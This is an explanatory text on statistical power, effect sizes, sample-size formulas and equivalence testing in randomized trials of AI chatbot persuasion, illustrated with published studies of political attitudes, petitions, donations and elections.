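# Statistical power, small effects and differences between people in trials of AI influence

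## What a randomized trial of AI influence measures

In a randomized trial of AI influence, researchers randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or do something else, then compare what the two groups believe, choose or do. Most of these trials involve chatbots that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually measure political attitudes, though some have counted donations instead. They assign people at random because those who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't in age, education, politics and much else, and simply comparing users with non-users would mix those differences with the chatbot's effect.

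The effects are often small compared with the differences between participants' existing opinions, so interpreting a result takes a little statistics and some care about units.

### One trial from start to finish

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three large trials in the UK using a design common in the field. They recruited adults through Prolific, an online marketplace where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, meant to screen out inattentive people, and was then randomly assigned one political issue. Three questions measured the participant's attitude to the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants then talked with an AI instructed to argue for a fixed position. These conversations could run from two to ten turns, and on average they lasted seven turns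 and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again.

An arm is a condition to which participants can be assigned. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome of people assigned to the AI minus the mean outcome of people assigned to the comparison condition. In an invented trial with 500 people in each arm, both arms start with an average near 50. After the conversation, the AI arm averages 58 and the comparison arm 54, so the estimated effect is 4 points. The AI arm's full rise of about 8 points can't be attributed to the AI because the comparison arm rose too, perhaps because people reconsidered their answers when asked the same questions again.

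In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) studied disclosure notices, and all three arms of their trial talked to the same persuasive chatbot. They report that the chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in their control group of UK adults. That figure is a change over time, and without a group that didn't talk to the chatbot, nobody can tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. Random assignment does support the comparison between arms. People who had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including its goal of changing their opinion, ended up 6.8 points less favourable to the policy than people who saw no notice.

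The first rating is still useful because adjusting for where each person started makes the estimate of the difference between arms more precise.

People who drop out after being assigned to an arm can bias the comparison. If some participants quit halfway through a conversation with the AI because it irritates them, those who remain in the AI arm will look more persuadable than the full group that entered it. People who fail a screening test before assignment don't cause this problem, because they belong to no arm. In the *Levers* trials, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a second rating, and there was some evidence that the arms lost people at different rates. The main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses with each missing second rating replaced by that person's first, which assumes that the dropouts' views had not changed.

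### Allowing for chance

Random assignment makes the arms of a trial alike on average, but not exactly alike. In the disclosure trial, the three arms had mean attitudes of 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 before anyone had seen a notice or a chatbot. That is a gap of two points between groups of about 500 people. Researchers would have to distinguish a two-point effect of an AI from chance gaps like this one.

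The standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's rating and the group's mean. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found it to be about 26 points before the conversation and 27 after, so people's ratings varied widely. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in who was sampled and who was assigned to each arm. It grows with the standard deviation and shrinks as the trial includes more people. In the invented trial, with 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference between arms is about 1.6 points.

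A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.9 to 7.1 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. For the 4-point gap here, it is about 0.01. By convention, a result is called statistically significant, whatever its practical importance, when the p-value is below 0.05, which means the 95% interval excludes zero.

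This convention allows two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. With a threshold of 0.05, one in twenty trials of an AI that has no effect will produce a false positive, on average. A false negative is a real effect that fails to reach significance. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. The invented trial has a power of about 72% if the true effect is 4 points, but only about 24% if it is 2 points, so roughly three out of four trials of the smaller effect would produce a false negative.

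A finding of "no significant effect" means little without its interval. In the disclosure trial, a label that identified the chatbot as an AI changed its persuasive effect by 0.06 points compared with no label, with a 90% interval from about −2 to +2, so any effect of the label is probably small. If the interval had run from −15 to +15, the same estimate would have been compatible with a large effect in either direction or none at all.

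*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about what AI causes, because early studies set precedents for a young field. It allows a looser standard for direct replications and for very large preregistered trials (those whose plan the researchers filed publicly before seeing data). The stricter threshold produces more false negatives. The invented result of 4 points would no longer count as significant, and the trial's power to detect a true effect of that size would drop from 72% to 39%.

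### Points, shares and standard deviations

Papers on AI influence usually state effects in percentage points (pp). One percentage point can mean either one point of movement on a 0–100 attitude scale or one more person in a hundred giving a certain answer, such as agreeing with a policy. The same ratings can produce effects of very different sizes on the two measures.

Suppose four people would rate a policy at 20, 40, 48 and 80 without the AI, and that a rating above 50 counts as support.

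| What the AI does | Ratings afterwards | Change in the mean | Change in the share who support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone by 4 | 24, 44, 52, 84 | +4 points | +25 pp |
| Moves only the firm supporter, by 16 | 20, 40, 48, 96 | +4 points | 0 pp |
| Moves only the person at 48, by 4 | 20, 40, 52, 80 | +1 point | +25 pp |

The share changes only when people cross the line, and it counts a move from 48 to 52 the same as a move from 5 to 95. The mean reflects all movement, including movement among people whose vote or decision was never in doubt. The share is better suited to elections, where crossings decide the result, but a researcher who wants to know whether an argument had any effect loses information by counting only crossings.

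In a fundraising experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional canvasser. Those who talked with the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. In the same experiment, the share of people who gave anything at all was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI.

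The same research team found that the AI shifted attitudes more than the various groups of human persuaders did, by about 4 to 8 points on the 0–100 scale. Among participants who initially opposed the position, the share who ended up supporting it was 16.5 percentage points higher when the persuader was the AI rather than a human. The second number looks much larger partly because the unit is different and partly because it excludes participants who already agreed.

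Percentages reported alone can also mislead. In the *Levers* trials, telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. On the attitude scale, the effect rose from 8.3 points to 10.6.

To compare results across different scales, researchers often report a standardized effect, commonly called Cohen's d, which is the effect divided by the standard deviation. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's instructions, the 6.8-point reduction was a quarter of a standard deviation (6.8 divided by 27), or d = 0.25. The same disclosure raised people's awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Because answers on that scale vary much less, the standardized effect was 0.49, about twice that of the 6.8-point reduction.

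The weakness of d is that it depends on how much opinions vary within the sample. When planning the trial, the two researchers equated 3.7 points with d = 0.15, because the standard deviation in a pilot study was 24.5. The final sample had a wider spread, so the same 3.7 points came to 0.14. That difference is trivial, but a sample of like-minded people could have half the spread, and the same change in opinion would then give twice the standardized effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for both raw and standardized effects, with confidence intervals, and warns against applying the customary labels of small, medium and large without a reason from the field in question.

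### Compared with what?

An average treatment effect is a difference between two arms of a trial, so it depends on the comparison arm as well as the AI. In the first of their experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, the persuasive AI moved attitudes by about 13 points, and elite competitive debaters arguing for the same positions moved them by 8.3. The AI's effect compared with the debaters was therefore 4.6 points. The larger figure estimates the AI's effect on people who would otherwise have heard no argument. A campaign considering whether to replace its skilled persuaders with AI needs the smaller one.

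The *Levers* trials compared talking to an AI with only reading a 200-word persuasive message written by one. Conversation moved people 2.9 points further than reading did for GPT-4o and 3.6 points further for GPT-4.5. Both groups received AI persuasion, so these differences measure what the back-and-forth adds, along with the extra time and material that come with it.

A trial can have its control group chat with a bot about an unrelated subject, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of talking to a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how discussion with chatbots changes views on policy proposals, had its control participants talk to the chatbot about travel. Half of its twelve topics were about relations between people and AI chatbots, and a pleasant conversation with a chatbot on any subject might shift someone's views on those.

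Comparing a chatbot fairly with a human persuader is hard. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate and a placebo video on an unrelated subject. The advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot conversation could last up to 500 seconds. Any difference between those two arms reflects length and interactivity as well as who is persuading, so the comparison is more between two ways of campaigning than between a machine and a person.

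Researchers who study how AI changes people's performance at tasks face the same difficulty in choosing a control group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 of them and found control groups that ranged from people with an internet search engine to people with access to human experts. One interviewee said that the effect is "always relative to something". The interviewees also worried that control participants might secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference, and that researchers can't hide from people that they are talking to an AI. In a persuasion trial, giving the control group an unrelated chat makes the chatbot equally novel to both groups. It helps less with participants who guess what the researchers hope to find, because only people in the persuasive arm have just heard one side of an argument.

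*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating each finding in a single sentence that names the population, the assigned condition, the size of the effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the disclosure trial, that sentence might read, "Among UK adults on Prolific in July 2026, reading the chatbot's instructions beforehand lowered support for the policy immediately after the conversation by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), compared with seeing no notice." This is clumsy, but much harder to misread than "disclosure halves persuasion".

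Effects tend to be smaller when the two arms are more alike. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AIs that had personal information about the participant with AIs that had none, the difference was 0.43 points. The invented trial with 500 people per arm would have about 6% power to detect an effect that small, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if there were no effect. The smallest effect a trial can detect therefore limits which claims about AI influence it can test.

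The same average effect can come from different patterns of individual change. In the table above, a mean change of 4 points came in one case from four people who each moved a little and in the other from a single person who moved a lot. Researchers can't construct such a table from a real trial, because each participant is assigned to only one arm and how they would have answered in the other remains unknown.

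## How many participants a trial needs

The number of people a two-arm trial needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, the standard deviation of the outcome, the significance threshold and the power. The effect usually matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

### From the standard error to the sample size

Suppose each arm has n people, and their ratings have a standard deviation of SD. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the mean of n independent ratings has a variance of SD²/n. When researchers subtract one arm's mean from the other's, the two variances add up to 2 × SD²/n. The standard error is the square root of that sum:

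standard error = SD × √(2/n)

At the 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly 1.960 standard errors would give a power of only 50%, because chance would push half of the estimates below the threshold. In a bell-shaped distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore lie 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold, which is 2.802 standard errors from zero:

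effect = (1.960 + 0.842) × SD × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n per arm = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × SD² / effect²

If the standard deviation is 30 on a 0–100 scale, a trial that aims to detect an effect of 3 points needs about 1,570 people in each arm (15.7 × 900 / 9). The table shows how quickly this number grows as the effect shrinks. Its last column assumes that researchers also asked for a rating before the conversation, a design discussed below.

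| Effect to detect | People per arm, SD of 30 | People per arm, SD of 27 | SD of 30, adjusting for a first rating (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 142 | 115 | 51 |
| 5 points | 566 | 458 | 204 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 1,272 | 566 |
| 1 point | 14,128 | 11,444 | 5,087 |

The standard deviation of 30 is an assumption. With the 27 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in their disclosure trial, every trial in the table would need 19% fewer people, and with the 24.5 from their pilot, a third fewer. Other measures vary more. In the pilot for *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), belief changes on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.43, or 36% of the scale's range. With that much variation, a trial would need about 40% more people than the table's first column shows.

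Researchers who already know how many people they can recruit can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, it equals about 2.8 standard errors. The invented trial from the previous section, with 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, has a minimum detectable effect of 4.4 points.

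*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that answer questions about videos, rightly warns against mistaking the minimum detectable effect for a significance threshold. It also says that smaller effects are "more often missed than found", which is slightly overstated. In the invented trial, any estimate above 3.1 points is significant, and a true effect of 3.5 points would produce a significant result about 60% of the time. A trial is more likely to miss a true effect than find it only when the effect is below roughly 70% of the minimum detectable effect.

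### Choosing the effect to plan for

Calculating how many participants a trial needs is easy once researchers have chosen an effect worth detecting. That choice takes judgement, and published power analyses show that researchers make it in different ways.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* bases its sample size on the smallest effect that its researchers cared about. They planned for 90% power to detect a standardized effect of 0.15, which they equated with a 25% reduction in the chatbot's persuasiveness. They assumed that other measurements would explain half of the variance in the outcome, and their simulation gave 500 people per arm, compared with 467 from the formula. They write of their choice of 0.15, "We have no scientific justification for this number." Readers can at least see what effect the trial was designed to detect and disagree with the choice.

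Another approach is to take the expected effect from an earlier study. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used the averages from a pretest to simulate a trial with 450 people in each of four groups. The simulated trial had 98.3% power to detect a standardized effect of 0.268, the difference between AI and human outreach when the message was informational. If the true effect were half as large, power would fall to about 52%, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Early estimates are often too large, especially when they come from small samples, so a trial planned this way needs a good margin of extra participants.

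A power figure also applies only to a particular test. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calculates that 731 people in five groups would give 95% power for a joint test of whether the groups differ at all. With about 146 people per group, a comparison between two of them has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.33 standard deviations at the usual 80% power. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is nearly 10 points, or about 6 if the researchers can adjust for a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one. The trial therefore probably can't distinguish two fairly similar training methods, although someone reading "95% power" could easily expect it to.

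*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for a standardized effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own. If the standard deviation is 30 points, that is an effect of 9 to 12 points. This is a reasonable target for a trial comparing a persuasive chatbot with no persuasion, since effects in earlier trials were around 10 points. It is much too large for a trial comparing two chatbots or two prompts.

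### What a first rating saves

People's opinions before a conversation predict their opinions afterwards, so much of the variation in the final ratings has nothing to do with the AI. Researchers can remove this part by including the first rating in the statistical model. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance remains. With a correlation of 0.8, that fraction is 36%, and the required sample also shrinks to 36% of its original size. A trial aiming to detect a 1-point gap then needs about 5,100 people per arm instead of 14,100.

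The saving depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.8 may be optimistic. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned their trial, they assumed that the first rating would explain 45% of the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.67. Detecting a 1-point gap would then take about 7,800 people per arm. On the same assumption, and with a stricter threshold of 2.5% to allow for two main comparisons, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculated that 500 people per arm would give 97.8% power to detect a standardized effect of 0.20. Without the first rating, the same calculation gives about 82%.

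Some researchers subtract the first rating from the second and compare the average changes, which removes less of the variation than adjusting for the first rating. The variance of a change is 2 × (1 − r) times the original variance, where r is the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of 0.8 therefore leaves 40% of the variance, compared with 36% after adjustment. At a correlation of 0.5, using changes removes none of the variance, while adjustment removes 25%.

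The rating has to come before random assignment, or at least before participants can learn which arm they are in, because a later rating might already reflect the treatment. Asking for a rating first may also shrink the effect that the trial is meant to measure, since people who have just stated an opinion may want to appear consistent when they answer the same question ten minutes later. Researchers usually accept this risk because the gain in precision is so large.

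### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is something like signing a petition, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who do it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how narratives affect high-stakes decisions, uses the resulting formula for the minimum detectable effect:

effect = (1.960 + 0.842) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the average share across the two arms. A trial needs about 1,570 people per arm to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. It needs only about 440 per arm to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, because answers vary less when nearly everyone gives the same one.

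Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people in the UK signed real petitions after talking to an AI. In the second of their two experiments, they aimed for 1,000 people in each of eight arms, each testing a different persuasion strategy, and 2,000 in a control arm. When two arms have different sizes, n₁ and n₂, the 2/n in the formula becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. The minimum detectable effect of a strategy compared with the control was therefore at most 5.4 percentage points, which is the value at a signing rate of 50%. The estimated effects ran from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the trial was easily large enough to show that every strategy worked. The top two strategies differed by only 2.5 points, and detecting that gap could take as many as 6,300 people per arm.

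A first rating may help less when the outcome is signing a petition. Researchers can't sensibly ask people to sign the same petition before and after a conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes to the petition and the organization behind it, but attitudes predict signing only imperfectly.

Turning a rating into a yes-or-no outcome increases the number of participants a trial needs, because the yes-or-no outcome ignores how far people moved. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 30, everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, and the AI moves everyone up by 5 points. The share of supporters rises from 50% to 56.6%. A trial would need about 890 people per arm to detect that rise, but only 566 per arm to detect the difference in average ratings.

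### Several conversations from one person

Having each participant talk to the AI about several topics is cheaper than recruiting more people, but ten answers from one person contain less information than ten answers from ten people. Some people are easily swayed on every topic and others on none. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from such stable differences between people. If everyone stays in the same arm for m conversations, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor known as the design effect:

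design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose 200 people have ten conversations each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. An analyst who treats all 2,000 as independent will calculate a standard error about half as large as it should be. If the AI had no effect, this mistake would produce a significant result about 31% of the time, instead of 5%.

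Each added conversation per person also gives less new information than the one before. With the same intraclass correlation, five conversations per person give as much information as 2.3 independent answers, and ten give as much as 2.7. If people differed less from one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the figures would be 4.2 and 6.9, so doubling the number of conversations would add much more. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) ran a pilot with 35 people who answered five questions each, simulated the full experiment 1,000 times, and chose ten questions per person as an efficient use of resources. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a pilot of 57 people to simulate trials of up to 500 and found that 300 would give more than 80% power. Simulation is often easier than a formula when people answer repeatedly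 and the tasks differ, but a pilot of a few dozen people provides only a rough estimate of how much people vary.

The design effect above doesn't apply if each person has some conversations in each arm. Comparing a person with themselves cancels out their general persuadability, so the trial can be more precise than one with the same number of answers from separate people. But the first conversation may change how the person responds to the second. In the first of their *Levers* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues held two conversations per person. When they compared prompts, they estimated the effects separately for each conversation and then averaged them.

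The same formula applies when participants influence one another. If researchers assign whole classrooms of 25 students to an arm and the intraclass correlation within classrooms is 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so the trial needs 2.2 times as many students as one that assigns students individually.

### Dropouts and control participants who use AI

To allow for dropout, researchers divide the required sample by the proportion of participants they expect to stay, which is 0.85 if they expect 15% to leave. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of persuasion and flattery in spoken conversations, the required sample was 277 people, according to the power analysis. The researchers raised the target to 325, which covers a loss of about 15%. Short online trials lose fewer participants. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% left after assignment.

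Recruiting replacements restores precision, but it doesn't remove the bias from selective dropout. A larger trial with the same selective dropout will produce a narrower confidence interval around a biased estimate.

Control participants who use AI anyway cause a different kind of loss, called dilution. If 20% of the control group use an AI and it affects them as much as it affects the AI arm, the difference between the arms shrinks to 80% of its full size. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial needs 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many people. It needs about twice as many if 30% of the control group use AI, and four times as many if half do. People in the AI arm who never open the chatbot also dilute the effect. If 20% of the controls use AI and 10% of the AI arm don't, 70% of the effect remains.

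This is a minor worry in a ten-minute persuasion experiment, where few people in the control group will look for a chatbot to argue with about the assigned issue. It's more serious in trials of how AI helps people with tasks. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted these with drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. The interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

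Control participants who used AI may have been the ones who found the task hardest, so excluding them would leave a stronger control group than random assignment created. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis, an approach called intention-to-treat. It also suggests estimating the effect on people who follow their assignment, as a secondary check. In the simplest version, researchers divide the diluted effect by the difference in AI use between the arms. This enlarges the standard error along with the effect, so it can't recover the lost power.

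### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers sometimes use the minimum detectable effect to interpret a result that isn't significant. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a result is informative only if the design could have detected an effect, so it reports minimum detectable effects. One of its tests had a minimum detectable effect of 1.09 on the study's scale of forecasting error, and the paper concludes that the test rules out effects of about that size or larger.

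A nonsignificant result doesn't necessarily rule out effects as large as the minimum detectable effect. An estimate of 1.9 standard errors isn't significant, but its 95% interval extends to almost 3.9 standard errors, well above the minimum detectable effect of 2.8. The minimum detectable effect is for planning a trial. Once the data are in, the interval shows which effects remain plausible.

An equivalence test is a formal way to decide whether an effect is too small to matter. Before the trial, researchers set lower and upper bounds for the effects they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is above the lower bound and one of whether it is below the upper bound. If both are significant at 5%, they conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits within the bounds. The interval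 is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose the invented trial finds a difference of 0.5 points between two chatbots, and the researchers had set equivalence bounds of ±3 points. The standard error is 1.58, so the 90% interval runs from −2.1 to 3.1. Because the interval crosses the upper bound, the researchers can't claim equivalence, even though the estimate is close to zero. If they had adjusted for a first rating that had a correlation of 0.8 with the final rating, the standard error would have been 0.95. The interval would then have run from −1.1 to 2.1, and they could have claimed equivalence with the same estimate.

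The choice of bounds can determine whether an equivalence test passes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether safeguards matter more to job seekers when a hiring AI makes more mistakes. The researchers set bounds of ±0.05 for how much a safeguard's effect could change as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. For a right to appeal, the 90% interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well within the bounds, so the test passed. For human involvement, the estimate of −0.046 was within the bounds, but its interval ran from −0.067 to −0.025, so the test failed. That interval also excludes zero, which is evidence of a change, though it may not be large enough to matter. With stricter bounds of ±0.03, the right to appeal would still pass, but two other safeguards, an explanation and a bias audit, would fail because their intervals extend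 just past 0.030.

Showing that an effect is small takes about as many people as detecting a small effect. With a standard deviation of 30, bounds of ±3 points and no first rating, 80% power requires about 1,710 people per arm if the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is 1 point, the requirement rises to about 2,780, because the interval is more likely to cross the nearer bound. Bounds of ±1 point would require about 15,400 people per arm even if the true effect were zero, and few trials of AI influence are that large.

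### Two proposals for stricter standards

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a higher standard for studies of harmful capability uplift, which is how much an AI system increases someone's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. They ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance threshold. They also want researchers who find no significant effect to run an equivalence test before claiming safety. They propose this standard because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

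*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tightens the significance threshold to 0.005 for novel claims. In the sample-size formula, 95% power changes the 0.842 to 1.645, and the 0.005 threshold changes the 1.960 to 2.807. Either change alone multiplies the required sample size by about 1.7, and both together multiply it by about 2.5.

The next table applies these standards to a gap of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 30 and a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8. The cost is based on paying each person £12 an hour for 15 minutes, which is approximately the rate in the petition experiments. It excludes platform fees, AI usage and the researchers' time.

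| Threshold and power | People per arm | Payments to participants, both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 80% | 566 | £3,400 |
| 5%, 95% | 936 | £5,600 |
| 0.5%, 80% | 959 | £5,800 |
| 0.5%, 95% | 1,427 | £8,600 |

These sums are modest for online survey experiments. A team that can pay for the weakest design can often pay for the strongest, and it's hard to defend a one-in-five chance of missing a real risk to save £2,200. If the gap is 1 point, each design costs nine times as much, and meeting both standards would cost about £77,000.

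The argument against 95% power is that the extra participants could take part in other trials. With 80% power, five trials of five real effects would find four of them on average. The same number of participants would be enough for only three trials at 95% power, which would find 2.9 effects on average and leave two untested. Researchers who want to know which of many techniques make AI persuasive do better with the five trials. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has more reason to choose 95% power, because correct results about other models won't help if it misses a danger in the one it releases.

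Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in what people can accomplish as an example of an effect worth planning for, and a trial can detect an effect that large with 95% power using relatively few participants. If 5% of people complete a dangerous task without AI and 25% complete it with AI, the trial needs roughly 80 people per arm for 95% power, compared with 50 for 80% power. It needs more people when unaided success is rarer. Detecting an increase from 1% to 5% takes roughly 470 people per arm for 95% power, compared with 280 for 80% power. A much smaller increase could still matter when the harm is severe, and a trial planned to detect a fivefold increase might miss it.

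The argument for a threshold of 0.005 is stronger when fewer novel claims are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. With 80% power and the usual threshold of 0.05, they would get 80 true posit 

results and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their positive results would be wrong. With the stricter threshold and enough extra participants to keep power at 80%, only about 5% would be wrong. But if half of the claims were true, only 6% of positive results would be wrong under the usual threshold, so the stricter one would help much less. The stricter threshold therefore makes most sense for surprising findings. It would be excessive for the claim that a persuasive chatbot changes attitudes more than an unrelated chat does, because large trials have already found this repeatedly.

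The guidelines exempt preregistered trials with at least 1,000 people per group. This makes sense because large trials detect more of the real effects, so a significant result is more likely to be real, and because preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. A large sample doesn't in itself lower the rate of false positives among AIs with no effect, which stays at 5%.

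Combining the proposals without recruiting more people would be a mistake. A safety trial with 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only 50% power at 0.005, so it would miss half of the dangers it was designed to find. If more participants aren't available, the usual threshold is safer for this purpose, and the false alarms it produces can prompt a second trial.

This matters most when participants are scarce. The median sample among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 people. Split into two arms, that gives a minimum detectable effect of about half a standard deviation. To meet both of the stricter standards for an effect of the same size, a trial would need about 280 people. One interviewee had already recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

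## Survey experiments on the size of AI influence

Conversations with an AI about policy issues have often moved people's opinions by 10 points or more on a 0–100 attitude scale. Effects have been a few points for choices between well-known candidates and in several studies of short messages, and summaries of this research commonly give this smaller figure. Effects in this section are in points on this scale unless the text says otherwise, and ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

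### Elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 for one to 100 for the other. They then talked to an AI that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

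None of these three experiments included a neutral conversation arm, so the main result in each country is the gap between people who heard from an AI on one side and those who heard from an AI on the other. If the two AIs are equally persuasive, each accounts for half of that gap. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, used the same comparison for people without strong views.

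| Vote | People compared | Gap between opposing AIs | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 1.4 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 5.0 |
| Polish presidential election | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 5.0 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | 11.4 |

The changes from people's first ratings in Canada and Poland are consistent with this halving. The AI arguing for Mark Carney moved Canadians 4.6 points towards him, and the one arguing for Pierre Poilievre moved them 5.2 points the other way. In Poland, each AI moved people 5.2 points.

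Halving the gap between groups that talked to opposing AIs matters when researchers compare AI with advertising. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, the US conversations raise support for a candidate by 2–3 points, while political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the 2–3 points are the gap between the two groups. Harris's share of vote choices was 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris arm than in the pro-Trump arm, and Trump's share was 2.2 points lower. Half of each gap is 1.5 and 1.1 points, so AI's advantage over advertising is smaller than it first looks.

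The same caution applies to a remark by David Rand, a senior author of the study. He said in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. That is close to the gaps between opposing arms in Canada, which were 8.4 percentage points for Carney's share and 9.8 for Poilievre's. Compared with people's own earlier answers, the standard version of the pro-Poilievre AI raised his share by 7.2 points, and the pro-Carney AI raised Carney's by 5.0.

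The US trial could detect such a small effect mainly because participants gave a first rating. Preferences between Trump and Harris were so stable that the statistical model, which relied mostly on the first rating, explained 94% of the variance in the second. The standard error was 0.44 points, but it would have been about 1.8 without the first rating. A gap of 2.9 points would then not have been significant, even with 2,306 people.

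### Messages and conversations about policy

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teaching controversial topics in schools (1,819 people). The AI argued against each person's initial view. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either made arguments or asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. The two control groups read or chatted about board games.

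Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and only the question-based conversation about immigration had no significant effect. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 points. Detecting a difference that small with roughly 310 people per condition requires individual changes to have a standard deviation of less than 7 points, which is possible if most people barely changed. A standard deviation that low would also imply confidence intervals of about one point either side of each estimated effect.

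In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested messages written by 24 language models on ten US political issues. They found an average effect of about 5.8 points in a sample of about 26,000 people.

Longer conversations have produced larger effects, such as 8.3 points from a basic instruction to persuade in the *Levers* trials and about 13 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders. The conversations in that comparison covered ten UK policy issues and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

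| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
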